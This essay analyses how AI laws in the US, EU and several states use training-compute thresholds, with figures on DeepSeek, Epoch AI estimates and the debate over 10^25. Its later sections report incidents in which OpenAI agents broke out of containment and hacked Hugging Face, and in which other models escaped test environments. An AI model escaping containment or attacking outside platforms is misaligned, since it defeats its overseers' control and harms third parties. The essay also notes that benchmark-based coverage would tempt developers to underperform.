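A mistake about which models a law covers does more harm than a missing exponent. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets SB 53's threshold because it is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which means a factor of at least a hundred. Two of the models a16z named, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B, were within about a factor of three of the threshold by August 2024. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, counts three models that SB 53 already covers, and Microsoft's AI chief puts the largest models of 2025 above 10^26 (Suleyman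 (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*). A legislator in another state who relied on Brookings would think the law applied only to future models, when companies already had to comply with it.

Research on AI journalism has looked more closely at whom reporters quote than at whether they get technical facts right. In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford University studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The AP's article on thresholds fits that pattern. It quotes a venture capitalist, the bill's sponsor, a campaigner for the bill, and researchers at two AI companies. Everyone quoted had a stake in the outcome or worked for an organisation that did.

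### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Midha had also reasonably asked what counts as the cost of training a model under SB 1047's cost threshold. The cost could include researchers' salaries, data, earlier training runs, or the cost of the model a developer started from. Seven months later, the answer mattered to stock market investors and the White House.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3, with a technical report that put its training cost at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than previously expected.

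DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days. The report stated that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure was based on rental prices for the chips, so it also left out the price of buying them, and it did not include salaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history. That total includes hardware the company also used for other work,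 so neither figure gives the full cost of developing V3 alone, and $5.6 million is not the cost of building DeepSeek.

Many news stories gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, although the figure covered only V3. They also compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which serve customers and train many models over several years. A fair comparison would be with the final training run of a similar American model. That January, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper rather than hundreds of times. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, but his figure is more believable because it was awkward for a company raising billions.

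The compute is easy to check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that V3 was well above the European threshold.

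The calculation also shows that DeepSeek's run cost little because it needed few operations. At the chip speed Clark assumed in 2024, 3.3 × 10^24 operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's pre-training took more than twice as many, so its operations were not unusually cheap. The surprise was how capable a model DeepSeek got from so few operations. This matters more to a legislator than the price, because a model good enough to alarm Silicon Valley fell below both thresholds. It would also have been exempt from SB 1047 on cost.

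The first politicians to react talked mostly about money and China. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call" for American industry. He also welcomed the news because companies might be able to get the same result for less money. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley instead urged the Commerce Department to tighten its controls on chip exports.

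Trump was right that training a model of a given ability was getting cheaper. But he was comparing "billions and billions" with the price of one training run, and a company repeating DeepSeek's work would also have to pay for the research that made the run so efficient. Warren and Hawley could object to the sale of Nvidia's H800 whether or not the training had cost $5.6 million, because Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the 2022 export rules.

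DeepSeek had disclosed what the figure left out, and engineers and analysts repeated the disclosure within days. The simplification became an error when other people repeated the number without its conditions. The same thing happened in September 2025, when a paper in *Nature* put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. That covered only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Reuters reported that the model had "cost just $294,000 to train" and compared this with Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI had spent much more than $100 million on its foundation models. Including V3's training, the total was about $5.9 million.

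## Legal texts: how compute thresholds were written and revised

The major laws and bills that set a training threshold all correctly state it as a total number of operations, though reporters and lobbyists sometimes described the 10^26 threshold as a speed. Successive drafts, and the reasons given for each change, show what else the drafters understood and whose objections they were answering.

| Text | Training threshold | Other tests | What it triggers | Status |
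|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, as a presumption | Officials can designate other models | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
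| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Model reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | As in California | Similar, plus independent audits | Enacted |
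| US FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for two higher tiers | Model reports and incident reports; audits for higher tiers | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

### A temporary figure that lasted

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model.

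A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The speed threshold therefore identifies clusters on which a company could train a reportable model within weeks. The drafters put a total and a speed in the same passage and made them consistent, so they understood the difference between the two units.

The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26, but it treated the figure as temporary. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the numbers in the order applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. A round number that no public model had yet reached was a reasonable starting point for a reporting requirement. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked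 the order.

The order's threshold of 10^26 remained in use after the order ended, because three states and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act adopted it. The Californian and federal texts also repeat the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which stops a developer from avoiding the count by switching number formats. A Senate bill, S. 5616, sets the same capacity for data centres as the order did for clusters. The copy on govinfo prints that figure as a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so it has no exponent that could be lost in copying.

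### Europe's presumption

EU legislators chose a threshold ten times lower and let providers contest the resulting classification. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk.

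The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the category. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, quotes a summary of the criteria, which include the number of parameters, dataset size, training cost, benchmark results and the model's reach, such as 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold misses.

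The Act's preamble states that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can amend it without a new law. European legislators evidently treated compute as a rough proxy, chose it because it was simple, and added ways to cover models below the threshold and exempt models above it. It is much less clear why they chose 10^25.

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on whether a model counts as "general-purpose" at all. A draft that April had suggested a threshold of 10^22 training operations. The final version raised it to 10^23, and the model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Act's preamble had given a billion parameters as a guide. By the formula given earlier, training a model that size takes 10^23 operations with about 17 trillion tokens, but only 10^22 with 1.7 trillion, so the final threshold leaves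 out more small models. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training exceeded it.

The American order applied a threshold of 10^23 to biological models, while in Europe the same number helps to identify general-purpose models. Anyone who mentions "the 10^23 threshold" in a briefing therefore has to specify which one they mean.

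### SB 1047 swaps performance for cost

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have accounted for algorithmic progress, because it would still have covered a developer who matched that performance with a tenth of the compute. But a start-up could not be sure in advance how well its model would perform, and as training methods improved, the test would have covered models that cost less and less to train.

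Later versions dropped the performance test and required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. Wiener then pointed to the cost figure to reassure start-ups.

In 2024 the compute test of 10^26 operations and the cost test of $100 million were almost the same, since Clark put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $104 million. But if a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy nearly 2 × 10^26 operations by 2026 and nearly 4 × 10^26 by 2028. The cost test was a concession to small firms, and it would have grown more generous because a model would have needed more compute each year to be covered, even as developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

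In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025.

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold and applied its heavier duties only to companies with high revenue. The duties changed much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 53 dropped from the earlier bill, including the shutdown requirement, precautions before training and annual audits. The record fits two explanations for why Newsom accepted the same threshold. He may have cared more about those burdens than about the threshold, or he may have thought that a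 rough filter was good enough for a law about disclosure.

### SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53 changed twice in two months.

| | Text of 8 July | Changes agreed for the 16 July hearing | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | No test | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties, no test for lighter ones |
| Models covered | All foundation models of a developer that has trained one above 10^26 | No change | Only models above 10^26 |
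| Updating the definitions | The attorney general, by regulation | No change | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides |

The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had published a proposal for transparency rules on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. The Assembly committee explained that a revenue test would spare smaller start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was far above $100 million, so the test would not exempt it. But the company had an interest in the bill, because it already published most of what SB 53 would require and wanted its competitors to do the same.

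The committee also justified the revenue test, less convincingly, as a response to the experts' report, which had warned that compute alone was an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. But a developer had to meet both tests to be covered, so adding revenue could only remove companies from the law, not extend it to dangerous models trained with less compute. The report had also cautioned against tests based on a developer's size.

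The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Their joint letter is quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53*, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The letter gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. The principle is sound, but the example doesn't support it, because the training compute for DeepSeek's V3 was far below 10^26 operations and removing the revenue test would not have brought it under the law. The associations also represent large technology companies, which would carry duties that smaller competitors avoid.

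The committee says the September changes were meant to "address opposition concerns". The changes narrowed the law in most respects but also restored light duties for developers of any size, whom the July amendment would have exempted.

Limiting the law to models trained with more than 10^26 operations received less attention than the revenue figure but may matter more. Under the July text, a company that had trained one very large model would have had to publish a report on every new foundation model it released, and explain which ones it left out of its safety protocol and why. Under the final text, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law even if the same company's larger model is covered. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. The law would have handled this better if it applied to companies rather than to individual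 models.

Both analyses make the familiar mistake of giving a compute threshold as operations per second instead of a total number of operations. In July the committee described covered developers as those with access to 10^26 "floating-point operations per second", although it had quoted the definition correctly sixteen pages earlier. In September it made the same mistake about SB 1047 but then described SB 53's threshold correctly.

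Yet the July analysis also explains that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and that compute may not remain the best proxy. The committee was right on both points, which matter more to the law's design than the unit does. The legislature also acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require more legislation. California's legislators knew the threshold could miss dangerous models and accepted that gap as part of a compromise that could pass.

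### Criteria for the next definition

SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments until June 2026.

The department must consult outsiders and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. If Congress adopts a definition, the department should follow it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The law then sets out three qualities that a good definition should have:

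- A developer should be able to find out whether the law covers it before it starts to train or deploy a model.
- Working this out should be simple.
- People other than the developer should be able to check the answer.

The experts' report had compared thresholds by nearly the same criteria, which it called "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". As explained earlier, training compute does well on all three, while capability evaluations do badly.

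None of the three qualities concerns how well a definition predicts danger. The definitions do have to reflect technological developments and cover models "at the frontier", but the frontier means the most advanced models, which may not be the most dangerous. The Assembly committee points out that the department can still recommend a capability test. To do so, the department would have to argue that identifying dangerous models more accurately is worth the loss of early warning and simplicity.

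These criteria are the best evidence that California chose a crude measure on purpose. The drafters asked for a definition that companies and officials could apply without dispute. If they had believed that 10^26 marked the point where AI becomes dangerous, they would have asked the department to find the new danger point each year.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished, and its scope differed from SB 53's. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The drafters included distilled models because a developer could use distillation to get most of a large model's ability into a smaller one.

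When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. Hochul said the aim was a unified benchmark among the leading technology states. New York, Illinois and California all applied a revenue test to large frontier developers by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws. Illinois went further on enforcement by requiring independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three laws had been enacted by October.

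Matching definitions save a company from doing three calculations with three results, but any flaw in the first law's definition also appears in the other two. California took the 10^26 figure from a revoked executive order, and the other two states mostly followed California. A legislator in a fourth state might wrongly conclude that three legislatures had each studied the question and arrived at the same number.

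### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It borrowed the state laws' 10^26 threshold and set a revenue test of $500 million for large developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. On 23 July they introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which kept 10^26 but replaced the revenue test with tiers and measures money over the previous three years.

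| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Report on each new frontier model and on safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also let a licensed outside organisation judge whether its precautions are adequate |

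In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says that linking coverage to research and development spending spares smaller firms unnecessary federal red tape. California had the same goal, but spending is a better measure of how much AI a company is building. A research company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be "large" under the FRONTIER Act, but probably wouldn't have been under the June draft.

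The tests still leave a gap because a company has to meet both. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it has any revenue. Such a company would not even reach the middle tier, which requires $50 million in revenue. It would have to report on its models and any safety incidents, but it would not face an outside audit. King strongly supports the bill but would make meeting either test enough.

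The bill's rule for updating the threshold is harder to defend. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it. In doing so, the official would have to aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. If better algorithms make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would have to recognise this but could not lower the threshold to cover the model. King wants the official to be able to move the threshold in either direction.

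The sponsors' published explanations give no reason for the one-way rule, so we can't tell from the record whether it was an error or a bargain. It resembles the mistake described in the experiments on exponential growth, in which people underestimate how fast something changes. But the drafters named algorithmic efficiency in the text, so they had at least heard of it. They may have wanted to ensure that only Congress could extend the law to more companies. The July version of SB 53 had a similar limit, since the attorney general could not add less wealthy developers without new legislation.

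The limit matters more here than in California because the FRONTIER Act does more than require reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use this power to suspend an equally dangerous model just below the threshold.

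The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations of the same kind, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was pushing for a committee vote that month and for new language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

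### Adapting an open-weight model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. A software firm downloads them and uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to adapt the model for banks, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Whether a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers the adapted model depends on whether it counts both companies' operations together.

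| Rule | How it counts | Is the software firm covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Fine-tuning of an already covered model, if it takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million | No |
| EU guidelines | Modifications that use more than a third of the original model's compute, here 3 × 10^25 | No |
| SB 53 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning | Probably not, but the text is unclear |
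| FRONTIER Act | The same sum, with a different definition of the developer | Unclear |

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One effect is that a company can't stay under the threshold by pausing its own training run at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the rest fine-tuning. The rule is easy to apply when a company improves its own model.

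Read literally, California's law makes the software firm's adapted model a frontier model, because the original training run and the firm's own run add up to more than 10^26 operations. However, the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the firm used only 2 × 10^25. On this reading, the firm has no duties, and neither does the original developer, whose own model stayed below the threshold. The frontier model would therefore have no frontier developer. A lawyer could also argue that the sum includes the original run, whoever carried it out, and that the firm therefore meets the definition.

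The second reading would be absurd if the published model were already above the threshold, because a hospital that made a small adjustment to it on a few rented chips would become a frontier developer. The drafters seem to have seen this problem and solved most of it with the words about the person's own use. The trade associations raised a related point in September 2025, when they asked California to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model that unrelated parties have substantially changed.

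The FRONTIER Act copies the sum but omits the words about the person's own use. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". The hospital's lawyer could still argue that this means the hospital's own computing power, but with less support from the text.

The bill also counts computing for any "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so the definition doesn't fit in a sentence about computing. The bill also refers to the threshold as "subsection (l)", although its definitions are numbered and the threshold is number 12. These look like leftovers from an earlier draft, and a committee could fix them easily. The fine-tuning question is harder, because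 a rule that excludes every adapter would also exclude a well-funded company that starts from someone else's weights and adds 9 × 10^25 operations of its own.

The European rule is the easiest of the four to apply if the adapter knows how much compute the original model took. Developers of open-weight models don't always publish that figure, so the guidelines let the adapter use a third of 10^25 as the threshold when the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 when it doesn't.

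### Other ways to decide who is covered

Drafters have tried several measures besides compute. The criteria in SB 53 help to explain why some of them lasted.

| Measure | Where it appears | Can a company know before training? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | SB 1047, RAISE as first passed | Roughly, since chip prices change | With access to invoices |
| Company revenue | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, FRONTIER Act | Yes | Easily for listed companies |
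| Spending on AI development | FRONTIER Act | Yes | With access to accounts and a rule on what counts |
| Number of users | EU AI Act | No | Only with the company's data |
| Capability evaluation | EU AI Act, SB 1047 as introduced | No | Only with access to the model |

Revenue became the usual addition in the American laws because it is easy to establish and the stated aim was to protect small firms. It is a poor measure of risk, since a company's income has no effect on whether its model can help someone make a weapon. But a rich company can more easily afford an audit, so revenue makes more sense for deciding how heavy a developer's duties should be than for deciding whether it has any. The September version of SB 53 uses revenue this way, unlike the July version.

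A weak model can do widespread harm through ordinary errors if 10,000 businesses run it, and user numbers help measure that risk. They don't measure the harm a model with no users could do if someone stole it. The EU can consider both kinds of harm because its law covers several kinds of systemic risk. The American texts focus on catastrophic risks such as weapons and major cyberattacks, and the number of customers is a poor guide to those.

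Since SB 1047 dropped its performance test, the American texts described here have put capability evaluations in developers' duties rather than in the definition of a frontier model. Under SB 53, a large developer has to describe how it tests whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk. This approach makes sense for models above the threshold, but a developer below it never has to describe any tests. King's proposal would fill that gap by classifying a model as a frontier model if it scored high on any one of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. Developers would then be somewhat less certain which models were covered, and they would have a reason to do badly on those benchmarks.

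Legislators can also leave the choice of measure to an agency, which can act faster and hire specialists. California moved away from this approach with each bill. SB 1047 would have created a board with power to change which models it covered. SB 53 at first gave a similar power to the attorney general, but was later amended to require only a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology. Companies that invest years ahead have good reason to prefer a definition that only a legislature can change, as do legislators who want to keep control of whom a law covers. But overworked members and staff will then have to relearn the argument about compute before they can change the threshold.

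## Measurements: which models the 10^26 line catches

When Executive Order 14110 appeared in October 2023, GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the order's 10^26 threshold. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the leading developers would pass the threshold in a little over a year and train every flagship model above it from then on, so "above 10^26" would mean much the same as "frontier".

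In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded the 10^26 threshold by outside estimates, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to cross it soon. DeepSeek's latest models were still below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

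### Counting from the outside

Most public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI's database, which includes 1,102 "notable" models. In Our World in Data's chart of the database, the highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is more than nine times California's threshold and 45 times the estimate for GPT-4. The top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

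Counts of models above each threshold are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a blog post on regulation, reports that Epoch's count of models above 10^25 had passed 30. The same post says training compute grows 44-fold a year, which is probably missing a decimal point, because Our World in Data puts growth since 2010 at about 4.3-fold a year. For 10^26, the public evidence supports "several" better than any exact number. Forecasts are even less precise, with *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projecting between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

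If a developer publishes a model's total training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, Epoch uses one of the two estimates described earlier, from chip records or from the model's size and training data. Under the counting rules in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the total includes fine-tuning, and an operation counts the same whatever number format the chip uses.

When a developer publishes none of these details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the number of training operations from benchmark scores. Its list of models above 10^25 operations includes such an estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a "low-precision" 3.6 × 10^25. At Clark's 2024 prices, that many operations would cost $25 million to $37 million, which roughly matches Amodei's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

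But this method assumes that a given score takes a given amount of compute. A developer that gets a high score from little compute will appear to have used more than it did. Such estimates also can't be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because they depend on that assumption.

Near the bottom of the list, Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, is listed at 1.1 × 10^25. That estimate is also low-precision, and an error of 10% could put the model below the European threshold.

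About half of the notable models Epoch tracks have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The European Commission should know more than Epoch, since providers have to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used. He said that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 operations, and some considerably less, according to IT之家.

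McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't say which ones were above the threshold. He also published no accounting method, though *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a follow-up post in which he clarified that the figure includes post-training. It is still unclear how Anthropic counts the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, or the compute behind a larger model that taught a smaller one. An official could not use his statement to decide whether the law covers a particular model.

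In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates models' compute from chips and prices, explained the error in his estimate for the Opus 4 models. He had guessed that they took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the Californian threshold, assuming the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips working in an 8-bit number format. After the disclosure, he thought 25,000 chips in a 16-bit format more likely. An H100 does about half as many operations a second in that format, so halving the number of chips as well cuts the estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25. Two reasonable changes to his assumptions therefore took the estimate from above the threshold to below it, which would exempt the models.

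Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 operations to train. These are guesses too, but they are consistent with McCandlish's "most".

Anthropic had reason to publicise the figure, because it had sold shares to the public in November and investors like to hear that a company trains its models cheaply. But McCandlish used the figure to argue for a lower threshold that would bring more Claude models under regulation, and he acknowledged that disclosing it hurt the company competitively. A company that wanted to avoid oversight would have done better to keep the figure private and let outsiders continue to overestimate it.

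### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish gave an example of what the threshold had missed. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the reliance on 10^26 operations.

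SB 53 requires an incident report only if the model and the incident each meet a threshold. The model must be a frontier model, which means it took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the incident must be serious enough, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A hack that hurt nobody could therefore go unreported even if the model was far above 10^26. Lowering the compute threshold would bring in smaller models without changing which incidents count, so a legislator who hears that an incident "didn't meet the threshold" needs to ask whether that means compute or severity.

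In September, after a series of such incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting review came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

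The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The review recommends wider incident reporting, which would address the second meaning of "threshold". It also recommends independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

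The release is vague about who should be covered. It says the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that includes a three-person company that sells an app built on someone else's model. A bill that put the recommendations into law would need to define "AI company", probably with a numerical threshold.

Legislators proposed one within three weeks. AB 1, introduced on 7 December by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also put outside evaluators in companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The bill has a reasonable chance of reaching a friendly governor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on the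 review's recommendations starting in January.

A week before the review, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer on applying SB 53. It describes the law as relying on developers to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government the power to check what they say. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

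The compute threshold first requires officials to trust the developer, which calculates its own total and uses it to decide whether SB 53 applies. If the developer concludes that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, it has no report to file on that model. Officials then have no disclosure to check and would need some other reason to ask about the model.

### The dispute over 10^25

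Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, became the best-known critic of that number.

In October, Sacks wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating on Capitol Hill and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the post, in which he also said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, he argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to bear than rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading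 models.

The hundredfold gap between the proposed threshold and the frontier is accurate for GPT-6 Astra if Epoch's estimate is correct, but not for the Claude models that McCandlish described. Those models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, so the threshold is less than a factor of ten below them.

The effect on start-ups depends partly on what 10^25 operations cost. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports that a run on the order of 10^24 operations cost about $4 million. At that price, 10^25 would cost up to $40 million. This is well above Clark's 2024 estimate of $10.4 million, even though computing has since become cheaper. The higher figure is probably the better guide because it is based on what a small company says it paid in 2026. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but most start-ups have no reason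 to spend it because they build on other companies' models.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for companies that train their own models. Even the top of the forecast range is only 306 models worldwide by the end of 2028, and many of those will come from the same few developers.

Sacks would have a stronger argument about companies that adapt open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, is below 10^26 but well above 10^25. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run. If it does, a start-up that fine-tuned Llama for accountants could become a frontier developer under a 10^25 threshold. This ambiguity affects few open-weight models at 10^26, but it would affect more at 10^25, and the drafters would have to remove it.

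Anthropic answers the cost argument by saying that its proposal is meant for large developers and that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. McCandlish thought his company trained more efficiently than others, but conceded that he couldn't see their figures. The two sides may be arguing about different parts of a bill. Sacks objects to classifying models above 10^25 as frontier systems, while Anthropic describes which developers the duties should apply to. SB 53 shows that a law can classify a small company as a frontier developer and still require much less of it than of a large one.

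A size test would change who is covered far more than the choice between the two exponents. SB 27, a second California bill from December, includes such a test. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill's limits on research computing would apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. The table applies three possible tests to four developers, two of them invented.

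| Developer | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 and over $1 billion a year in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, with a run on the order of 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A start-up that spends $80 million to train a model with 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
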